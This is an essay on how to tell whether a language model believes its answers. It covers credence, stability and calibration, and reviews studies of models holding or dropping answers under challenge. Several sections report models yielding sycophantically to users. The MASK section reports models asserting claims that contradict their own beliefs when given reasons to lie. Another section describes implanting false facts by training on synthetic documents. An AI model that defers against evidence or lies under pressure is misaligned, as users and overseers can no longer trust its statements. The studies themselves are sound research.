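A calibration method might turn 18 yeses out of 20 into a 65% chance that yes is correct. This figure comes from the model's record on other questions, so it need not match the model's own credence, if it has one. It also doesn't show whether the model believes its answer or merely gives it. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires in people, including whether a high credence is enough.

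### Belief as high credence

In everyday speech, belief is all or nothing. Someone believes that a bridge opened before 1900, disbelieves it, or suspends judgement. The simplest way to connect belief with credence is the Lockean thesis, named after the philosopher John Locke. On this view, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold, such as 90%. The threshold can't be below 50%, because then someone with a credence of 50% would believe both the claim and its opposite.

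The Lockean thesis conflicts with another plausible principle, that someone who believes two claims should also believe that both are true. Henry Kyburg showed this in 1961 with the lottery paradox. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets will win, and all are equally likely. A ticket holder's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 99%, so by the thesis she believes it. The same goes for every other ticket. If she combines these 100 beliefs, she believes that no ticket will win, although she is certain that one will. Raising the threshold to 99.9% doesn't help, because the problem returns with 10,000 tickets.

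A model that always picks the likelier option would give the same pattern of answers. In every run, it would answer that each individual ticket will lose and that some ticket will win. These answers can't all be true, but the credences behind them may be coherent.

David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) concerns an author who has carefully checked every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 claims, her credence in each is 99%, and errors are independent, then her credence that all are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. According to the Lockean thesis, she believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one is false.

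Most people would say that the author believes what she wrote. Many hesitate to say that the ticket holder believes her ticket will lose, and would say only that she believes it will almost certainly lose. Both have a credence of 99%, so if this difference is real, belief must depend on something besides the level of credence.

Kyburg's own solution was to give up the principle that beliefs can be combined. This makes beliefs much less useful in reasoning, since if a plan relies on ten independent claims, each with a credence of 90%, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. We could instead require a credence of 100% for belief, but then people would believe almost nothing. Other accounts keep a lower threshold and also require stability.

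### How much evidence lies behind a credence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. Relevant new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

Suppose Ana and Ben each set their credence that the next train will be on time to the share of punctual trains they have seen. Ana has seen 10 trains, 9 of them on time, and Ben has seen 100, 90 of them on time, so both have a credence of 90%. If the next five trains are all late, Ana's credence drops to 9/15, or 60%, while Ben's drops only to 90/105, or about 86%.

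In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced resilience as a measure of this difference. The resilience of a credence is 1 minus the largest change that any evidence in a specified set would cause. If the only evidence in the set is five late trains, Ana's credence has a resilience of 0.70 and Ben's 0.96. The result depends on the set, since 50 late trains would lower Ben's credence to 60% too.

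A credence can be resilient without being high. After thousands of tosses of a fair coin, a few more will hardly change a 50% credence that the next toss will land heads. Conviction requires a credence that is both high and resilient.

When a tester gets 18 yeses in 20 runs, all the runs come from the same model and the same prompt, so none of them adds evidence about the bridge, unlike Ana's trains, each of which was a separate observation. Going from 20 runs to 200 adds weight to the tester's estimate of the answer probability, but not to the model's credence. A model could answer yes 90% of the time whether it had seen one passing mention of the bridge in training or thousands.

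### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb's theory combines a threshold with a demand for stability. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, presents it at article length, and *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of slides, gives the central definition. A proposition $X$ is stable at the threshold $r$ if

$$P(X \mid Y) > r$$

for every $Y$ that is compatible with $X$ and has a probability above zero. The credence in $X$ must therefore stay above the threshold whatever else the person might learn, as long as it doesn't rule out $X$.

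In a lottery with a million tickets, the credence that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9999%. If we learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is compatible with ticket 1 losing, the credence falls to 50%. The claim therefore fails the test at any threshold of 50% or more. The only stable proposition is that some ticket will win. A ticket holder who follows the theory doesn't believe that her ticket will lose, so the paradox doesn't arise.

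A claim can be stable without being certain. Suppose someone's credence is 60% that a bridge opened in the 1880s, 30% that it opened in the 1890s and 10% that it opened in the 1900s. The evidence that would most lower their credence in "before 1900", without ruling it out, is evidence that rules out the 1880s. Their credence would then be $0.30/(0.30+0.10) = 75\%$, still above a threshold of 50%. In the theory, a person's beliefs are all the claims that follow from one stable proposition, so someone who believes two claims also believes their conjunction.

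The result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we split the 1890s into ten years with 3% each, the evidence might leave only 1899 and the 1900s, and the credence in "before 1900" would fall to $3/13$, or 23%. But if we distinguish only "ticket 1 wins" from "ticket 1 loses", the lottery claim passes. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way. However, fine distinctions can leave people with very few beliefs, and *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. The preface paradox is also awkward for the theory, because if beliefs can always be combined, an author with a 5% credence that her book is free of errors can't believe every claim in it.

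### Accepting a claim without believing it

People can also treat a claim as true without believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), calls this acceptance and describes it as a policy of using the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think. During a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and people can't adopt it at will.

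In the same year, Michael Bratman emphasized that acceptance depends on the purpose. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project assumes that the costs will be at the top of the estimated range, because it would be bad to start something they can't finish. If they were betting on the actual cost, they would reason differently, although their credences would be the same.

A forced yes may not even amount to acceptance. A model that has to reply with one word does no further reasoning in which it could use the claim as a premise, so its answer may be only a guess. It would be more reasonable to call the answer acceptance if the model went on to plan repairs on the assumption that the bridge was built before 1900. Before calling it a belief, we would also want the model to keep this assumption when the purpose changed. A model with a credence of 60% might answer yes in a quiz,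 where a mistake has no consequences, but not rely on the date in a grant application. Asking the quiz question 20 times can't reveal this, because the purpose is the same in every run. The format also rules out suspending judgement, so a yes doesn't show that the model has settled the question.

### Whether language models have credences at all

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model generally mean it literally. They also argue that models may well have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do, the usual ways of measuring credences may not work.

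Economists often treat credences as a convenient way to summarize someone's choices. Keeling and Street use the term in a stronger sense, for a mental state that helps cause behaviour, as credences do in people. A computer could have such a state if a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of.

The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe the layout. It might use degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might also rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes that read a model's activations can also predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This suggests that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the information takes the form of a belief. Keeling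 and Street point out that a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might record only true or false, without degrees.

Their doubts about measurement apply to all three common methods. Stated confidence is itself sampled, so whether a model with a credence of 75% outputs that figure depends partly on chance. The tester could ask 100 times and see where the percentages cluster, but this only replaces a single draw with a distribution of answers.

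That distribution depends on the temperature and sampling method the user chooses, whereas a credence would presumably be part of the model. Keeling and Street reply, in the method's defence, that one choice of settings is not arbitrary. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, so the token probabilities at that temperature are the ones that training has shaped, and sampling from all tokens leaves them unchanged.

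With these settings, the answers reproduce the token probabilities, but this doesn't prove that the token probabilities express a credence. The argument is also weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning, which can push an answer's probability far above its chance of being right.

### From words to propositions

Token probabilities have a further problem. They apply to words, while credences apply to propositions, so we need a rule that connects the two. Keeling and Street call such rules bridge principles and consider three. To compare them, suppose a tester asks whether a bridge opened before 1900, without requiring a yes or no, and the model gives these probabilities to the next token:

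| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% |
| "Sure" | 10% |
| "No" | 5% |
| "Probably" | 42% |
| Unrelated words | 3% |

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 40%. This fails because it ignores "Sure", which means the same thing here.

Under the additive principle, the credence in a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the words that mean yes, which is 50% here. But the probabilities of the words that mean no add up to only 5%, so the credences in the claim and its opposite don't sum to 100%. Some of the missing probability is on words unrelated to the question.

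The normalized principle divides the probability of the yes words by that of the yes and no words together:

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.10}{0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05} \approx 91\%$$

This removes the unrelated words, but it also removes "Probably", the model's most likely reply, which suggests that the model is less than certain. Keeling and Street object that if "Yes" counts because of its meaning, "Probably" should count too. But there is no obvious way to include it, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability. It isn't clear what single credence follows from a 50% chance of a plain yes and a 42% chance of "Probably".

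A tester can avoid having to interpret "Probably" by requiring a yes or no, but this prevents the model from giving that answer. Such a rule also doesn't determine which wording of the question to use, even though equivalent wordings can give different probabilities.

### Defining credence by assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, adopt nearly the same ratio as the normalized principle, but as a definition of credence:

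$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that affirm $p$ when the model is asked "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that deny it. The affirming replies include longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more".

The definition of credence deliberately leaves out hedged replies so that researchers can check whether a model's hedges match how strongly it believes something. They couldn't check this if the hedges helped define the credence.

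This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "Probably", but it doesn't make the ratio a good measure of belief. In the example, the 91% describes only the 55% of cases in which the model would give a plain yes or no. A model that always picks the more probable option would get a credence of nearly 100% for a claim to which it assigned a probability of only 60%. Hofweber and colleagues also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence, but a higher ratio on a single question doesn't guarantee this. They restrict the definition to "revealed belief" because it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

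The definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its opposite to add up to 100%. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 100% as a norm for rational believers, and they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model's credence is 90% that a bridge opened before 1900 and 60% that it opened in 1900 or later. The squared errors add up to $0.1^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.37$ if the bridge opened before 1900, and $0.9^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.97$ if it didn't. With credences of 65% and 35%, the totals would be 0.245 and 0.845. The second pair is more accurate whichever claim is true, so a believer who aims at the truth has no reason to keep the first.

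Not every model is trained to give true answers, however. Hofweber and colleagues argue that falsehood alone makes a belief defective, but not an imagined scene. A model trained only to predict text meets its training objective when it predicts a popular misconception where people usually write one. Its internal states may represent the world, but on this view they aren't beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that rewarding truthful answers in training can change this, but concede that human raters reward the answers they believe are true.

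This fits poorly with the evidence on calibration. Base models are the most likely to have answer frequencies that match their chance of being right, but on this account they generally have no beliefs. The stage of training that may give a model beliefs can also make that match worse.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can respond to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats text in the prompt as evidence. Models answered with high confidence when this text supported the correct answer and with low confidence when it was irrelevant. Low confidence is an appropriate response to irrelevant text only if the model would have been just as unsure without it.

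### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. We can find out which of two events a person considers likelier by offering them a dollar if one of them happens and asking them to choose which. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and change its activations, which they can't do nearly as precisely with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

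- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled questions to which the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives compatible results for a claim, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other claims.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts but had been trained without negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if they included some negated sentences in the training. The probe had picked up something that matched the truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners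 believe could also be fairly coherent.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the representation by altering it and seeing whether the model's answers change accordingly. For example, they could shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims.

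Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their standards. The evidence on uniformity was somewhat unfavourable in 2024, since one study had found that models seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That argument looks weaker now, because Smolin and Wilder later found that a single inferred number per case predicted many different decisions, and concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. This supports the idea that something like a credence guides the answers, but doesn't identify what it is inside the model.

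### Measuring stability in models

A credence that predicts decisions well may still be easy to change. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned Leitgeb's test into a score in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and applied it to 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025. They trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, using statements about made-up places and drugs as examples of "neither". They counted a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe classified it as true.

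They then combined each belief $P$ with other statements $x$ that the model did not reject, in the form "Given $x$, $P$", and applied a probe to each combination. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. If the probability stays above it for 80 of 100 statements, the stability score is 0.8. This belief would fail Leitgeb's own test, which allows no exceptions.

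The typical model had an average stability score of 0.88 for beliefs about city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for drug uses. A belief's probability alone explained between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability, so two beliefs with the same probability can have quite different scores, like Ana's and Ben's credences about trains.

The score may not measure what their example illustrates, though. The location of one city is rarely evidence about the location of another, so a rational believer should ignore most of these additions and score close to 1. A low score could mean that unrelated text disturbs the model or the probe, rather than that little evidence supports the belief. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave scores much closer to 1 but ranked the beliefs similarly, so Dies and colleagues trust the ranking more than the numbers. They also note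 that a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable but not reliable.

To see whether the scores predict behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. Their measure of movement counts both increases and decreases in the model's support for its first answer, so a large movement doesn't necessarily mean that the challenges reduced that support.

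## Tests of whether a model holds to its answer

Suppose a tester asks two models whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and each answers yes in 18 of 20 runs. After every yes, the tester writes "Are you sure?" Model A nearly always repeats its answer, while Model B usually switches to no. The two models have the same agreement rate, but A looks more committed to its answer.

We can observe a model's commitment to an answer by testing whether it keeps the answer when challenged, bets on it, and relies on it in later reasoning and action. Conviction also requires a high and resilient credence, and a model can hold to an answer without one. If a developer tells a model never to change its answers, it may defend a random guess as firmly as a well-known date. A tester should therefore also check whether the model gives up its answer when given good evidence against it.

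Yielding is ambiguous too. Suppose users ask "Are you sure?" after 10% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Being asked the question then divides the odds that the answer is correct by three. A credence of 90% falls to 75%, so the model should still say yes, while a credence of 60% falls to 33%, so it should switch. A model that says yes 18 times out of 20 could have either credence. A model might also switch without any change in credence because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

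### Whether models defend their most confident answers

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) challenged seven models with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether each kept its answer. They measured confidence separately with P(True), the probability a model gives the token "true" when judging its own answer. For the three open models, they also sampled 100 answers and calculated the share that matched the original.

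They then sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers. A correlation of +1 means the model kept its answers more often in each successively more confident group, and −1 means it kept them less often.

| Model and confidence measure | Predicting program output | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Graduate-level science | School mathematics | Average |
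|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probability | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, token probability | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probability | −0.16 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, share of matching answers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

All seven models are now old. GPT-4o and the open models date from 2024, and the two Gemini models from 2025.

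Llama's score of −0.89 means that it gave up its more confident factual answers more often than its less confident ones. But the same model scored +0.64 on the same questions when confidence was measured by the share of matching answers. The negative score may therefore be due more to a poor measure of confidence than to strange behaviour under challenge.

The score also doesn't measure how often a model yields. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same score on factual questions, but GPT-4o kept 57% of its correct answers to them and Gemini kept only 24%. A model would score +1 even if it kept 50% of its answers in the least confident group and 51% in the most confident one, as long as the share rose slightly at each step.

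A model can get a positive score without defending its answers. If it ignored both its first answer and the challenge and answered again, it would repeat an answer that has 90% probability more often than one that has 50%. To rule out this explanation, the tester needs to know how often the model changes its answer without a challenge.

### Doubts and contrary opinions in newer models

As a control, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection and counted only the difference. They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, though nine of them ran without visible reasoning.

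Some objections only expressed doubt about the model's answer, and others asserted the opposite answer. On 240 short moral stories, how far doubt moved a model was almost unrelated to how far a contrary opinion moved it (average rank correlation −0.01). A fairly confident contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini switch 38 percentage points more often than in the control, while mild doubt added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the contrary opinion added 13 points and mild doubt added 22. A model's resistance to "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor predictor of how it would respond to "I think the answer is no."

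Both kinds of objection had a nearly 40-point larger effect on stories where at least 4 of a model's 21 earlier answers went against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. A split of 18 to 2 is between these groups. But even on the unanimous stories, Claude Sonnet 5 switched 17.5 points more often after a contrary opinion than in the control. The objections had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5 at any level of agreement.

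With yes/no answers, objections also pushed models towards the word "no", whichever verdict that word expressed. On arithmetic questions, a fairly confident contrary opinion lowered the combined rate of "yes" answers to a question and its opposite by 13.5 points on average across six models. Some of Model B's switches from "yes" to "no" could therefore come from a preference for the word "no". The tester can check this by asking whether the bridge opened in 1900 or later, because the model then has to say "no" to keep its view.

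Huang and Zhang also used the arithmetic questions to distinguish correcting an answer from simply giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 15% of its control replies, but in 70% to 91% of its replies to most of the civil objections. When it wrote one out, it ended with the correct answer about 85% to 94% of the time. Haiku 4.5 often gave in without showing any work, and after a contrary opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. The experiment can't rule out that some models recalculated without writing it down.

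Sonnet 4.6 could correct itself because it could repeat the calculation, but a model that recalls a date has less to check. On short factual questions, *Not One Belief* found that challenges without new information made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on "Are you sure?", describes a switch away from a correct answer as "instability or undue deference". These are different explanations, and either could account for the switch.

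Some tests also give the model an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) used plausible arguments for wrong answers, and models gave in more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. But a plausible argument is some evidence, so a model that can't find the flaw may be right to lower its credence. The test can't distinguish this from deference.

### How a model can both cling and overreact

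Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London studied why models sometimes refuse to change an answer and sometimes drop it too easily (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025, and found similar patterns in some other models of the time, including GPT-4o.

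The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also mentioned another, made-up model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was hidden.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was hidden, it never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence, even though this gave it no new information about the city. Gemma's tendency to keep the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. When the researchers presented an obviously wrong answer to an easy question as Gemma's own, Gemma changed it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply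 copying the answer it saw.

Contrary advice had too much influence. Suppose the model's credence in its answer is $p$, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-a}{a},$$

so the model should switch only if $a$ is greater than $p$. These are the confidence levels below which Gemma switched more than half of the time when its first answer was hidden:

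| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes' rule | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, but its advice still often changed Gemma's answer. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

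Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't fully explain these results, because it should also exaggerate the effect of supporting advice, and because it doesn't explain why the model clings to its first answer. Conversational patterns in the training text might explain the results. People may mention a contrary answer mostly when the first answer was wrong, and speakers may seldom reverse themselves without a reason. A model that had learned both patterns could behave like Gemma without any general drive for consistency or oversensitivity to criticism.

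Huang and Zhang found another reason not to treat a model's persistence in an answer as confidence in it. Giving a model its earlier rationale as well as its verdict made it about 3 points less likely, on average, to yield to a contrary opinion. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but offered no argument, had much of the same effect.

### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

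Kumaran and colleagues told the model how accurate the adviser was, whereas Pal and colleagues had models estimate the strength of the evidence themselves. From each of 767 patient records in a diabetes dataset, they showed a model some of the measurements, such as age or blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the added measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been.

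The actual second answer differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and 33 to 50 points for the others. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

The use of token probabilities may partly explain the results. Suppose a model's credence in diabetes is 40%, and the new measurements are twice as likely with diabetes as without it. Its credence should rise to 57%. If the model always picks the likelier option, its token probability for "T" will jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Bayes' rule applied to the first token probability would predict almost no change, so the test would record a large error even though the model updated correctly. Even if the test measured credence well, a mismatch could come from a poor estimate of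 how likely the new measurements were rather than from a failure to update.

### Bets and other actions

A bet gives the model something to gain or lose, at least within the prompt. Pal and colleagues measured each model's beliefs about 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They then showed the model a market probability and asked it to bet part of an imaginary $100.

The right bet depends on the market price as well as the model's belief. If the market puts yes at 70%, a bet on yes costs 70 cents for each dollar it might pay. A model that gives yes a 60% chance should bet on no, even though it thinks yes is more likely. Even by this standard, each model bet on the side implied by its measured belief at most 79% of the time in every version of the test. The GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. Every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side in all the trials with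 a fair coin, so difficulty with betting doesn't explain these errors.

But the model's belief may have changed before it placed the bet. The betting prompt showed the market probability and told the model to form its own estimate. A model that had first said 50% might see a market probability of 45%, lower its estimate to 44% and bet on no. The test would count this as a contradiction. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistencies may come from how they measured confidence.

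Newer models look more coherent in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, which stated a bet's payoffs but gave no market estimate. Smolin and Wilder described decisions in three ways, fitted their method to two of them, and used it to predict choices under the third. For the most capable models, the method ranked cases almost perfectly by how likely the model was to act. The probabilities a model stated after reading a reasoning text also generally predicted its decisions better when it made them after the same text rather than a different one. Some of the earlier gap between belief and action may therefore come from measuring them in separate conversations.

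A model's stated belief and its action can disagree even when they are measured together, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found in a game with hidden information. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a formal check. If a model acts on its stated belief, then once we know that belief, knowing its action shouldn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of a disease and recommends screening half of them. If 35% of the screened group have the disease and only 5% of the others do, the model used information that its stated 20% left out. But passing this check doesn't prove that the model acts on its stated belief, because a model that chose at random would also pass.

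Actions can also change while beliefs stay much the same. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' preferred actions along with six reports about the current state of their environment. At least one report switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred action. In the other cases, the agents may have become more or less sure of their reports, or they may have revised their plans. A model that drops a plan to repair a nineteenth-century bridge may still give the same date for the bridge.

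### Statements under pressure

A model that gives in may also give an answer it doesn't believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The MASK Benchmark* with 1,500 examples. They first used three neutral prompts to ask the model about a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For claims with only two possible answers, they added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief. Otherwise, they compared its belief with its answer to a prompt that gave it a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement.

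The ten models with published figures contradicted their own beliefs at rates ranging from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest.

Ren and colleagues count these contradictions as lies, but a model may treat the request as a writing task rather than as a request for its own claims. The scenarios imply an intent to mislead, but the benchmark includes no separate test of whether the model has one. Some models reported afterwards that they had lied, which makes the writing-task explanation less likely, at least for those models.

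The belief half of the test doesn't reliably show how confident a model is. A model that always picks the likelier option could give five matching answers with a credence of only 60%. But a model that says yes 90% of the time, independently for each prompt, would give five yeses in only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of cases. In most of the others, it would count as having no belief.

Indirect questions would still be useful after Model B gives in. Without mentioning the dispute, the tester could ask whether a photograph from the last day of 1899 might show traffic on the bridge. If B answers that it might, its earlier "no" was probably just a concession to the user. If B answers that the bridge wasn't open yet, the challenge has changed what B assumes, at least in this conversation.

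### Beliefs that researchers put there

Researchers can also implant a false fact in a model and test how deeply the model accepts it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. In one version they put the fact in the prompt, and in another they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if it were true.

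Both versions applied the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates that depended on them only indirectly. The researchers also put both versions under pressure, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted version often gave up the false fact, but the trained version usually defended it, which shows that a model can hold firmly to a wrong answer.

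Some implanted facts passed one test and failed another. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Probes of a smaller model's activations could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the probes may have detected other traces of the synthetic documents.

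Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. After training on ten thousand facts, it did so for 86% of simple questions about new facts, up from 9%. When they asked whether it was sure and told it that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up these facts more often than separate models gave up facts learned from documents.

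Sutradhar and Roger point out that behaviour can't show whether a model believes a fact or has only learned to act as if it were true, so they also checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's activations as it answered. They did so no more often than when the model recalled true facts, which is some evidence against hidden disbelief. But the model could still represent the fact as false in a way this method doesn't detect.

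### Two models with 18 yeses each

With more follow-ups, the tester can rule out some explanations for the difference between Models A and B. Suppose the tester continues each of the 18 conversations that produced a yes in several ways, and also tries the same challenge on a very easy question:

| Follow-up | Model A still says yes | Model B still says yes |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge question again, without a challenge | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
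| "Are you sure?" | 17 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| "Are you sure?" after a yes to "Is 9 greater than 7?" | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| A newspaper report of the bridge's opening in 1903 | 17 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

Model B keeps its answer when the tester only repeats the question, so variation between answers doesn't explain why it gives in when challenged. Low credence is also an unlikely explanation, because B gives in almost as often on a comparison that it surely gets right. It is probably deferring to the user, or it may tend to answer "no" after any challenge. The tester could distinguish these by challenging its answer to "Is 7 greater than 9?", where the correct answer is no. B's credence about the bridge could still be 60% or 99%.

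Model A keeps its yes after the bare challenge, but also after a newspaper report that should have changed its answer. This looks more like rigidity than well-founded confidence. If A had kept its yes in only 2 of the 18 conversations after the report, its behaviour would fit a high credence that responds to good evidence. Even then, it might have kept its yes after "Are you sure?" only because its own yes was visible. The tester could check this by attributing the yes to another model, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and seeing whether A still answers yes when challenged.

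## Questions that have no agreed correct answer

Suppose a tester asks a model whether a town's old bridge is more beautiful than its new one, and the model says yes in 18 of 20 runs. The tester can't use a labelled set to turn this 90% agreement into a calibrated probability. Calibration compares confidence with how often answers are right, and questions of taste, value or preference have no agreed right answers. Even if moral claims are true or false like any others, as some philosophers think, the tester can't look the answers up.

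A tester could use human opinion as the answer key, but this would replace the original question with a factual one about what people prefer. If 70% of a town's residents prefer the old bridge to the new one, a model that gives the old bridge a probability of 70% would count as calibrated. A model could also predict the residents' preferences perfectly and still always choose the new bridge itself.

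Without an answer key, a tester can still reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same, check whether answers to related questions are consistent, and compare the principles a model states with its choices in particular cases. Passing these tests doesn't show that the model is right about the bridge, but it gives the tester better grounds for calling the model's answer a preference.

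### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a large-scale test of whether models' answers are consistent with one another. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt listed two outcomes as options A and B, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two options and pooled the answers from both orders.

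They then fitted a random-utility model to the choices. A utility is a number that represents how much a chooser values an outcome. In a random-utility model this number varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher number at the time. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. If the utilities of $x$ and $y$ are independent, their difference is also normally distributed. The gap between the two means, counted in standard deviations of that difference, is

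$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability that the chooser picks $x$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $d$. It is 50% when the two means are equal and 90% when the gap between them is 1.28 standard deviations, which gives 18 choices of $x$ out of 20 on average.

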